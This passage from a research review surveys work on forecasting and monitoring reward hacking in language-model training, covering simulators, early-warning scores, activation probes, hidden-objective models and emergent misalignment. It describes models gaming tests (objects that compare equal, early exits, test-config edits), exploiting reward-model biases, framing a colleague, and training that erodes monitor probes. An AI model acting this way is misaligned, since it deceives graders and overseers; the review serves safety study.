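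Hacking also began earlier when easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct programs compete with the hacks. That would fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits spread on hard problems and stay rare on easy ones.

### When the initial rate is informative

Jessica Li reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), published by Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement learning runs. She trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using a particular word. Each run lasted 100 steps and rewarded a different word.

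| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Words that were more common at the start took over sooner. Above about 1%, a word took over three to five steps earlier for each doubling of its initial frequency. The order of the rarest words is less certain, because all the frequencies are consistent with counts out of 640 stories, in which case "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" would have appeared only once, twice and three times. A sample of 100 stories before training would probably have missed "Tuesday", yet it had reached 47.7% of stories by step 100.

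Another experiment in the same post shows why this pattern doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues. The model had to write a short text that met a list of constraints, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas, and the hidden reward was always for using the word "silver". The experiment changed only the scoring of the visible task. The prompt stayed the same, so the word's initial frequency did too.

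| How the visible task was scored | Visible score during training | Steps until half of the texts contained "silver" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit only for meeting every constraint | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest constraint counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Full credit for meeting any one constraint | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the constraints | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
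| Average over seven constraints | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

If every response fails the visible task, or every response gets full marks, the hidden word alone determines which responses training reinforces. When responses differ on the visible task, training also favours the better texts, so the hidden word spreads more slowly. As a precaution, Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", which rules out "silver", but the model hacked more readily because the visible task had become harder to improve on.

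The prompt's wording also affected the timing. "Silver" took over at step 64 with no extra instruction, but at step 41 when the prompt told the model not to write about metals, possibly because mentioning metals made the word more likely. The difference was smaller in a 3-billion-parameter model, where takeover came at step 66 without the instruction and step 53 with it.

The findings disagree less than they seem to. In the forest stories, the training recipe was fixed and only the exploit changed, so the runs differed mainly in the exploit's initial frequency. Lyu and colleagues' exposure score likewise ranks exploits that compete under the same training conditions. Deng and colleagues compared whole recipes, which varied in learning rate, problem order and competition from correct answers. A developer can use initial frequency to decide which exploit to watch, but also needs to know the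 recipe to predict when that exploit will take over.

A timing rule from one training recipe can also fail badly on another. Lyu and colleagues' rule, which divides 281 by exposure, would have predicted the takeover by "copper" at about step 700, but it happened at step 45. The gap would be even wider with their threshold for onset, which was much lower than half of all responses.

The starting policy's training history may also matter, and the initial hacking rate doesn't measure it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) restricts its experiments to models from late 2024 because later models had usually been trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which could influence how hacking emerges.

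### Simulating a run before paying for it

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, that accounts for the whole training recipe. It tracks only how often the policy would produce each kind of answer to each problem, and doesn't model the network's weights.

The first step is to sample the starting policy on every problem and estimate the shares of its programs that are correct, hacks, or neither. Suppose the shares for one problem are 25%, 5% and 70%.

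SimHack then follows the recipe's schedule, drawing the prescribed number of rollouts for each problem at random from those shares. With 16 rollouts, it might draw four correct programs, one hack and eleven failures. About 44% of 16-rollout draws would contain no hack, so training would have none to amplify. Simulated runs therefore diverge early, as real runs of the same recipe do.

Next, it scores the rollouts relative to others on the same problem, as GRPO does, and updates the shares. It works with the logarithm of the ratio between each share and the share of failures, to which it adds an offset $\Delta$. The offset starts at zero and changes at each step according to

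$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t \odot \Delta_t + b_t).$$

Here $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The term $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes training has already made, while $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on all the rollouts drawn at that step, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The full version also smooths the updates over time. If a step raises the offset for hacks by 0.5 and the offset for correct programs by 0.1, the shares in the example become 26% correct, 8% hacks and 66% failures.

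SimHack repeats the whole simulation 100 times, which gives a distribution of onset steps.

The strength of these effects has to be estimated from real training. Each problem has one set of learned numbers for how strongly its rollouts affect other problems, and another for how strongly other problems affect it. Deng and colleagues chose the values that made the behaviour in a few *reference runs* most probable. For their main test, they used ten reference runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then forecast how the 4-billion-parameter model would behave under eight recipes that differed in the order of the problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate.

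They ran each of the eight recipes ten times to check the forecasts. For comparison, they used five of those real runs to predict the other five and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs of the recipe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss on the early-onset estimate | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across the eight recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

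The simulator predicted onset more accurately than five real runs of the same recipe because onset varies so much between repetitions that the median of five runs is a noisy estimate. Averaging over 100 simulations removes most of the chance variation. The simulator has errors of its own, but here they were smaller than the noise in five runs.

These averages include one recipe, with a lower learning rate, on which both methods had an error of exactly zero. Deng and colleagues set the onset to the final step when hacking never reaches 50%, so hacking probably didn't take over within the time allowed. Without that recipe, the errors in the median are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs. SimHack had the smaller error on six of the remaining seven recipes.

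A cautious developer would care more about the early-onset estimate, the step before which hacking takes off in only a fifth of runs. The loss in the table penalizes late forecasts more than early ones. On this measure, SimHack beat the five real runs on only four of the seven recipes. It is therefore better at predicting when hacking takes off in a typical run than in an unusually early one.

### Choosing a safer order of problems

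Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to look for an order of problems that would delay hacking. They designed several orders by hand, chose the four with the most promising simulated results, and trained the model on them. On average, the model trained for 96.6% more steps before hacking took over than it did with four standard orders. Before that point, it also wrote correct programs without hacking 4.7% more often in relative terms.

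Across the eight orders, simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. But it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the simulator, because the researchers had designed the new orders to delay hacking, and the comparison includes no hand-designed order that SimHack ranked low. One of the four standard orders also put the most hack-prone problems first, which may have made the average easier to beat.

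The learned effects between problems can also identify the problems where rewarding a hack most encourages hacking elsewhere. In the runs where passing the prompt's examples was enough, many incorrect programs with ordinary mistakes passed. Clear hard-coding was much rarer, but it eventually took over. This fits Zhang's finding that wrongly rewarded programs don't spread when they have little in common. In the problem that SimHack ranked as most influential, a sampled program returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. A developer could inspect the highest-ranked problems before training and repair their tests.

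The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for an average run of the larger model, so they save compute if they replace at least three full runs. The 133 GPU-hours exclude the initial sampling. For the main loophole, the researchers drew 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, or about a million in total. That is roughly 20 times as many as an average run of the larger model generates at the usual 256 per step. Sampling takes less compute than training, and one set of samples can be reused for every recipe with the same starting policy, but a developer comparing only two or three recipes may save no compute.

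SimHack also needs reference runs in the same environment. The values it learns are specific to each problem, so a developer who adds new tasks has to collect new reference runs. The smaller model must also discover the exploit in those runs, or they will contain no information about how it spreads.

To use SimHack, a developer needs a detector that can label each rollout. Deng and colleagues could do this by checking every program against a full set of tests. If a detector misses a kind of hack, SimHack will count programs that use it as correct or failed, and the forecast will leave that hack out. The method therefore helps most when developers can recognize an exploit but can't easily remove it.

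### Signs that appear before hacking is common

The simplest way to predict a takeover during a run is to track the hacking rate, but this gives little warning. In Prime Intellect's runs, the word "silver" went from appearing in almost no responses to about half of them in roughly 20 steps. The variance of the hidden reward within a group also rose, and peaked within two steps of the takeover. It peaked there because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of responses that contain the word. This is highest when $p$ is 0.5, which is also the point at which the word counts as having taken over.

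Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an earlier sign of hacking in what the model can explain about its tests. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an Alibaba coding model, on competition problems with an incomplete set of tests. A program could exploit these tests by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, exiting before the tests could fail, or adding a configuration file that changes how the tests run. The researchers kept a complete set of tests out of training, and counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

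The measured ability is called PRIME, after the paper's title, and is divided into three components. *Correctness self-assessment* is judging whether a program does the intended task. *Proxy recognition* is predicting whether the tests will accept it. *Exploit reasoning* is identifying how a program could pass the tests and still fail the task.

The researchers measured each component in three ways. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems and scored it from 0 to 5. At each checkpoint, the researchers also showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked it a direct question about each component, and the same judges scored the answers. Lastly, they looked for the components in the model's activations. They subtracted the average activation on low-scoring examples from the average on high-scoring examples and used the resulting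 direction as a detector.

The table shows when each component passed a threshold of 0.25 in the direct answers, and when it became detectable in the activations.

| Component | Question about a given program | Step, from answers | Step, from activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness self-assessment | Does it solve the intended task? | 27 | 22 |
| Proxy recognition | Would a limited set of tests accept it? | 47 | 43 |
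| Exploit reasoning | How could it pass the tests but fail the task? | 103 | 96 |

Hacking itself did not reach 25% of rollouts for two evaluations in a row until about step 164. Nearly a third of the exploit mechanisms that the model could explain when asked directly did not appear in the reasoning it wrote while solving problems, so a monitor that read only that reasoning would have missed them.

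To forecast hacking, Beigi and colleagues combined the components into one score, the share of a fixed set of hacked programs for which all three answers scored at least 4 out of 5. The score passed 35% at about step 124, some 40 steps before hacking became sustained. They call the 35% threshold descriptive, so it wasn't tested on new runs, but they report that the score also passed nearby thresholds before hacking became sustained.

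They then took 200 checkpoints from before the onset, grouped them by current hacking rate and by score, and recorded the hacking rate 20 steps later.

| Combined score | Later rate, if now below 5% | Later rate, if now 5–15% | Later rate, if now 15–30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had high scores reached a hacking rate of 37% within 20 steps, while those already hacking 15% to 30% of the time but with low scores reached only 25%. A developer who watched only the current hacking rate would have worried more about the group that went on to hack less.

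### Doubts about the early-warning score

The judges scored how clear and specific an answer was, without checking it against test results. For correctness self-assessment, the scoring guide gives 4 points for a clear assessment of whether the program does the task, and 5 if the model supports it with concrete details. A model that confidently calls a broken program correct could therefore score well, and this probably happened. The self-assessment score passed its threshold at about step 27, but at step 40 the model still treated 82% of the hacked programs as correct solutions in its reasoning. By step 200, that share had fallen to 14%.

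Human annotators agreed with the judges on 92% of 600 audited examples. This is good evidence that the judges applied the guide consistently, but the annotators were checking the same kind of score. Comparing the model's answers with the results of the complete tests, which Beigi and colleagues already had, would be more informative.

The questions may also supply part of what they are meant to detect. The proxy recognition question asks the model to consider an incomplete set of tests, and the exploit reasoning question asks for a way to pass the tests while failing the task. A model that is good at reviewing code could answer both well without having learned anything about the tests used in its own training. Scores rose during training while the questions and programs stayed the same, which counts against this as a full explanation. But the order in which the components rose might partly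 reflect how hard the questions are.

The 200 checkpoints are also much less informative than 200 independent runs. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are almost the same model, so they tend to have similar scores and outcomes. The score and the hacking rate also both rise during training, so among checkpoints with the same current hacking rate, those with higher scores may simply be later in the run. Beigi and colleagues compared the score with the current hacking rate, but not with the step number. If hacking usually takes over at about step 164, a developer who repeats the recipe could predict a lot from the step number alone.

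Checkpoints from before an onset also come only from runs that went on to hack, so they can't show how often the score would give a false alarm. In another experiment, the score would have badly overpredicted hacking. At about step 180, when the model was hacking in 40% of rollouts, the researchers began rewarding it according to the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the score stayed at about 73%.

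The score still indicated a risk that the hacking rate did not. When the researchers brought back the incomplete tests after 80 steps, hacking reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A high score seems to mean the model could start hacking quickly if the grader rewarded it. To forecast whether it will, a developer also needs to know whether the grader still accepts the exploit.

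Scores aren't comparable between models either. After training, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B scored 82%, the highest of any model tested, but hacked in 48% of rollouts. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 78% and hacked in 65%. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training kept Llama from doing some of the hacking it could explain.

The score did help predict which exploit would come next. The researchers resumed training from the same step-180 checkpoint with two of the three exploits blocked. Hacking concentrated on the remaining one, and the model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use did.

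They also tested whether the directions in the model's activations contribute to hacking. Removing all three directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or one associated with coding success. Coding accuracy outside the test environment fell only from 61% to 59%, whereas removing the coding-success direction reduced it to 44%. So the effect on hacking didn't come simply from making the model worse at programming. However, removing the three directions also increased ordinary failures on the training tasks and reduced the number of programs that passed the incomplete tests and partly passed the complete ones.

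This supports a causal role for the directions in a model that has already learned to hack, but it doesn't establish that their early rise causes the later hacking. The researchers also computed the directions from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had taken over, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. As with SimHack, a developer would need an earlier run that ended in hacking before they could monitor a new run this way.

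### Monitoring activations as the model writes

Another approach detects hacking within individual responses, which could help where no test can label them. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models on either ordinary instructions or examples of reward hacking. They used sparse autoencoders to re-express the activations in four layers, then trained a linear classifier on each layer to tell which version of the model had produced them. The monitor averages the classifiers' outputs over a response and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

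They tested the monitor on unseen models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two kinds of data, and compared its classifications with GPT-4o's. The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect), which combine the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that get flagged.

| Share of hacking examples in fine-tuning | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
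| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many responses were hacks. If 80% were hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.89. The classifiers also learned to tell two fine-tuned models apart, so they may have picked up other differences between the datasets, such as style or subject. The reference verdicts came from another language model, which can also make mistakes.

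The average output of Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor rose with the share of hacking examples in the fine-tuning data. Running the monitor on successive checkpoints might therefore show hacking spreading through a training run, but they tested only finished models. The monitor can also give an early warning within a response. Its signal was strongest near the start of the reasoning in Llama but grew towards the end in Qwen, so checking only the opening words would work better for Llama. Neither pattern shows how many training steps remain before hacking takes over.

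### When training uses the monitor

If a developer adds a working monitor to the reward to discourage hacking directly, the model may change in ways that lower the monitor's score without removing what the monitor was built to detect.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a number puzzle in which the prompt forbids the model to open a file containing the target. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of rollouts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a penalty based on a direction in the activations, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

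The effect on the original probe depended on how the penalty reached the model. In one version, training could lower the penalty by adjusting the activations directly, so that the same text would get a lower score. The probe's balanced accuracy then fell from 98% to 57% by update 150 (guessing scores 50%). In the other versions, the penalty only affected which rollouts training reinforced, and the probe kept an accuracy of 87% to 90%. The model's behaviour looked equally good either way, so the developer couldn't have detected the damage to the probe by counting how often the model opened forbidden files.

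A new linear probe trained on the later checkpoints reached 97% to 98% in every version, so the information was still there. A probe can also lose accuracy when there is no hacking to hide. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a run in which a probe penalty fully suppressed hacking, but the model's representations kept drifting in a way that would probably have made the probe miss later hacks.

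A developer who wants to keep using a probe as a warning should therefore test it on labelled examples throughout training and retrain it when its accuracy falls. Fel and colleagues had plenty of examples because their starting model already opened the forbidden file in about 15% of rollouts. For an exploit that the starting policy almost never uses, a developer would have to write the examples by hand or take them from an earlier run in which the model hacked.

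## Forecasting approval-seeking and test-passing in capable assistants

Most of the proxies in the experiments above are concrete, like the word "A" at the start of a prompt, the background of a photograph or an edited test file. Developers of capable assistants also worry about abstract proxy goals, such as "be approved of" and "pass the test". An assistant that pursues approval might agree with one user's mistake, pad an answer for another and play down its own error to a third. No single cue or exploit covers all three behaviors, so a measure that works for cues may not forecast approval-seeking.

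### When the model can detect both features

Extractability helped predict what GPT-2 would do because the two features in a pair often differed greatly in how easily the model could detect them. A capable coding assistant may be good at judging both whether a program is correct and whether the tests will accept it. Suppose a developer measures both features with the earlier schedule of 400 labels, where the first 100 labels take 100 bits for any feature. If each remaining label takes 0.02 bits for passing the tests and 0.03 for correctness, the totals are 106 and 109 bits, and the ratio is 0.97. A single confident mistake by the probe can add 6.6 bits, which is more than the three-bit difference between the totals.

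The ranking may be clearer on very hard problems, where a model might be able to tell that a program will pass its tests but not whether it is correct. But developers also have the most trouble judging correctness on those problems, so they may lack the labels to train the probe.

### Features and dispositions

Even a large difference in extractability wouldn't settle which goal a model adopts, because a goal is a disposition to act on a feature. Two assistants might both predict the tests' verdict correctly 95% of the time, but one submits any program it expects to pass, while the other uses the same prediction to find and fix incorrect programs that would pass. A probe for the verdict could give identical readings on both. Beigi and colleagues found a milder case, in which a Llama model could explain exploits better than a Qwen model but used them less.

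*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as having an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including settings absent from training. The paper also distinguishes a model that has learned the particular behaviours a reward model scored highly from one that does whatever it believes reward models prefer. If both models read that reward models have begun to favour code blocks, only the second model will start adding them to its answers.

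This is a problem for listing rival goals and measuring each one, because a model with the general objective can adopt a behaviour that was not on the list, did not appear in its earlier samples and was never rewarded.

### Biases that training never rewarded

Marks and colleagues deliberately built a model like this. They invented 52 reward-model biases, such as preferences for chocolate in every recipe and for unidiomatic variable names in Python code. They generated 522,670 documents that presented the biases as findings of an Oxford study, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, on the documents.

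Next they fine-tuned the model on answers that exploited 47 of the biases, then ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning with a simulated reward for exploiting the same 47. The documents also described the other five biases, but exploiting them did not affect the simulated reward, and the researchers filtered out fine-tuning examples where those five could have applied. The table shows how often the model exploited a bias when it had the opportunity.

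| Stage | The 47 rewarded biases | The five held-out biases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After training on the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The model ended up exploiting the held-out biases more than twice as often as the original model did. A forecast based on exposure would have missed this because the grader gave no extra reward for the held-out biases, so Lyu and colleagues' adjusted score would have been zero for all five.

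Before fine-tuning, Marks and colleagues took two measurements that are relevant to the forecast, though they did so to check their method rather than to make predictions. On a multiple-choice quiz about the fictional study, the model assigned the correct answers an average probability of 90%, compared with 42% for the original model. Its propensity to exploit the biases had hardly changed. Knowledge was therefore a better warning of later exploitation than propensity was, but a developer who relied on knowledge alone would have wrongly expected exploitation to rise as soon as the model learned about the biases.

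Knowledge did contribute to the result. The same training without the documents raised exploitation of the held-out biases only from 17% to 20%.

The propensity reading also depended on how the documents were formatted. The researchers put a tag at the start of each document so that the model would be less likely to produce similar documents unprompted. Without the tag, training on the documents raised the rate of exploitation. A developer who sampled only the tagged version would have seen a model that knew about the biases but exploited them about as often as the original model.

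There is some doubt about how much of the rise came from a general objective. Marks and colleagues found that a held-out bias had slipped through the filter in a few fine-tuning examples, so they repeated the experiment without fine-tuning. Exploitation of the held-out biases still rose during reinforcement learning. But in that run, an answer that exploited a held-out bias could earn reward if it also exploited one of the 47, so training would have reinforced both kinds of bias if they tended to occur together. The researchers think the most likely reason for such a link is that the model associated both with pleasing reward models, which would itself be a general disposition.

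Another test used biases the model had never encountered. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which described a new reward-model bias, and asked about a different article. They measured how often the answer followed the new bias, then subtracted how often it did so when the article attributed the same preference to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. This difference was near zero before fine-tuning and rose during the later stages. The researchers couldn't explain why it also rose, though by less on average, in models that had never seen the documents.

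This last measurement tests for the disposition directly, and a developer could take it on any starting policy. Here it would have been falsely reassuring, because the disposition appeared only during the training whose results the developer wanted to forecast.

### One starting model, two training methods

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B and the same documents. They replaced the later stages with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For each prompt, they sampled six answers, counted the biases exploited in each, and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest.

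DPO increased exploitation of both the rewarded and the held-out biases. Fine-tuning the same model on only the high-scoring answers increased exploitation of the rewarded biases but reduced exploitation of the held-out ones. Because both methods started from the same model, no measurement of that model could have predicted both outcomes without taking the training method into account.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter explains the difference. It probably missed some examples where a held-out bias could have applied but the answer didn't use it. Supervised fine-tuning on those examples would teach the model not to use the bias either. In a DPO pair, both answers usually lack the held-out bias, so the pair mainly teaches the contrast between exploiting biases and not exploiting them.

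The Llama model gave weaker evidence of a general objective than the original model. In the test with news articles, it favoured the preferences of reward models only slightly more than those of other groups, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the original experiment, this difference grew by 11 percentage points. The replication supports the finding that models can exploit known biases without being rewarded for them, but it is much less clear that they will seek out new ones.

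### From coding hacks to wider misconduct

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as cheating to pass tests, may make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect in models that had learned to hack the company's own coding environments. The models had first learned about the hacks from their prompts or from synthetic documents. The documents alone didn't raise the misalignment score, so measuring misconduct before reinforcement learning would have given no warning.

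In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models and environments. In one version, they trained four models on about 70,000 documents describing three hacks, then gave them programming problems where those hacks would work, using prompts that didn't mention the hacks.

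This is one of the few studies of abstract goals in which the researchers measured availability before reinforcement learning. They found that the documents had taught the models about the hacks but mostly had not made them more likely to hack unless the prompt mildly encouraged it. They also measured misalignment before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Misalignment after the documents | Learned to hack | Misalignment score after reinforcement learning, two runs |
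| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | No significant change | Yes | 12.8% and 10.0% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Significant rise | Yes | 6.3% and 5.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | No significant change | No | not given |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Significant rise | No | not given |

Early misalignment predicted neither whether a model would learn to hack nor its final score. It rose in one model that learned to hack and one that didn't, and the model with the highest final score had shown no significant change at the start. Knowing about the hacks also wasn't enough to make a model use them. The GPT-OSS models did learn to hack when the researchers combined the documents with a prompt that described the hacks and asked the model not to use them.

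The comparison between the families is confounded because the Olmo models started from checkpoints that had not yet been post-trained, while OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-OSS models. That earlier training may have made the GPT-OSS models resistant to hacking in a way that a test of knowledge would not detect.

The broader misconduct also came mostly from one of six tests, which checks whether the model will frame a colleague. In the run that scored 12.8%, the model failed this test 65% of the time. The scores match a simple average over the six tests, so this one contributed 10.8 of the 12.8 points. The smaller Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misalignment when trained the same way with the hacks disabled, so hacking may not explain all of its score.

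Golechha and colleagues found that the training method also mattered. In runs where they penalized models for drifting from their starting point, the models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning often described an honest attempt at the problem, and they misbehaved less elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues suspect that these models had memorized the hack without reasoning about it. If so, two models could hack equally often but generalize differently, and a forecast of the hacking rate alone wouldn't distinguish them.

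### Measuring a disposition towards the grader

Availability may still be the right quantity for abstract goals despite these results, because most of the measurements that failed were of knowledge, particular behaviours or misconduct in general. A disposition can also be more or less available, and researchers can measure how strongly a model already tends to act on what a grader rewards and how readily training strengthens that tendency.

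Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a measure of how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, carried out the work with OpenAI. The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a coding style, such as a compact form of loop called a list comprehension, while another authority prefers the opposite style. The other authority may be the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

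$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model uses style $f$, $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ is the other authority's. If the copy whose grader likes comprehensions uses them 70% of the time, and the other copy uses them 40% of the time, the gap is 30 points.

Including an authority who disagrees with the grader helps rule out other explanations. A model that has read a lot about comprehensions may use them more often simply because they are familiar, or because it infers that users like them too.

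Højmark and colleagues measured the gap at several points in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. The gap tended to grow over the run, while the model's preferences among the other authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero. The researchers then had the documents describe either a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost or one that rewards honestly admitting failure. At a late checkpoint, the model's honesty depended heavily on which documents it had read, much more than at an early checkpoint.

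They also checked the measure on models whose training they knew. A version of GPT-OSS-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers then trained three versions to favour the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. In a test on short Python tasks, each version's largest gap favoured the authority it had been trained to favour.

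This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the availability of "do what the grader rewards" apart from any particular cue. A developer could apply it to a starting policy, but Højmark and colleagues used it to track a training run, so they didn't test whether a larger gap at the start leads to more reward-seeking at the end. In the o3 run, the early readings were low, but the disposition still grew. EleutherAI's estimates of rare exploits had a similar weakness, and their slope was more informative than their level. A useful next experiment would test whether the early slope of the grader gap predicts its later size, although each reading requires fine-tuning two more copies of the model.

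A forecast of reward-seeking would also differ from a forecast of reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can hack by habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to earn reward.

The forecast is hard to score because a reward-seeking model may also do well on the tests that developers use to look for misalignment. Developers already miss serious problems in finished models. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

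### Narrow and general solutions

One explanation for why training on particular tricks produces a general disposition is that the general solution is easier to learn. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything, and both would fit the training data. Soligo and colleagues, cited in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability and found the general one much easier to reach.

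This compares how available two dispositions are, but only for harmful advice. If the result carried over to reward hacking, a single tendency to do whatever the grader accepts could be easier to learn than dozens of unrelated tricks, as the hidden-objective model's behaviour suggests. Making the comparison requires training models towards both solutions, so a developer could do it in a small trial before the main run, but not from the starting policy alone.

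Zhang and colleagues also looked for the narrow solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They hoped that one schedule would teach the advice without the wider misalignment, but none produced a meaningfully better-aligned model at the same or lower training loss.

A model's accuracy on a task before fine-tuning may help predict how far misalignment will spread from that task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this on synthetic tasks by recording how accurately an aligned model performed each one, then fine-tuning the model on misaligned answers from one domain and measuring the change in the others. Misalignment spread much further on tasks the model had learned well. A developer can measure that accuracy in advance, but the comparison covers only six tasks. The result also suggests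 that a more capable assistant could generalize more widely from the same bad examples.

But models don't always learn the general solution. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. Larger models tended to show more of it, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. The models usually mastered the task before they became misaligned, so stopping early usually avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of task performance. A forecast based only on the ease of the general solution would have produced many false positives among the smaller models, and the forecaster would also have needed to know when training would stop.

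Superficial features of the data can also change the result. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, but this effect came largely from differences in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. An apparent difference in how easily a model learns two dispositions may therefore partly reflect a difference in the length of the example answers.

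### Reading the training data

In a blind audit of the hidden-objective model, three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the objective. A fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams all found the documents about reward models, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining documents they received. Developers have the training data before training begins, so they might be able to use it for forecasts as well as audits.

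*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given failure, such as sycophancy or reward hacking. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift caused by harmless fine-tuning. The test questions used datasets not used to build the forecaster, and five models more capable than any it had learned from.

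Their best forecaster combines four measurements that are available before the target model is fine-tuned:

- how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs with other models and datasets
- how coherently the new dataset encourages that failure, as judged by a language model that reads samples from it
- the highest coherence score the dataset gets for any failure, which indicates how broadly it encourages misbehaviour
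- how often the target model already shows the failure

A logistic regression turns these into a probability. On the test questions, the forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (coded as 0 or 1), was 0.134. This is a moderate improvement over always forecasting 22%, the approximate share of test cases in which failures increased, which would have scored about 0.172. Language models asked directly for a forecast had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance.

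The forecaster relied almost entirely on how broadly the dataset encouraged misbehaviour. The target model's existing failure rate, which resembles propensity, was only a weak signal. This makes sense in supervised fine-tuning, where the examples supply the behaviour. This reliance also makes the forecaster better suited to predicting whether a dataset will cause misbehaviour than which proxy goal the model will adopt.

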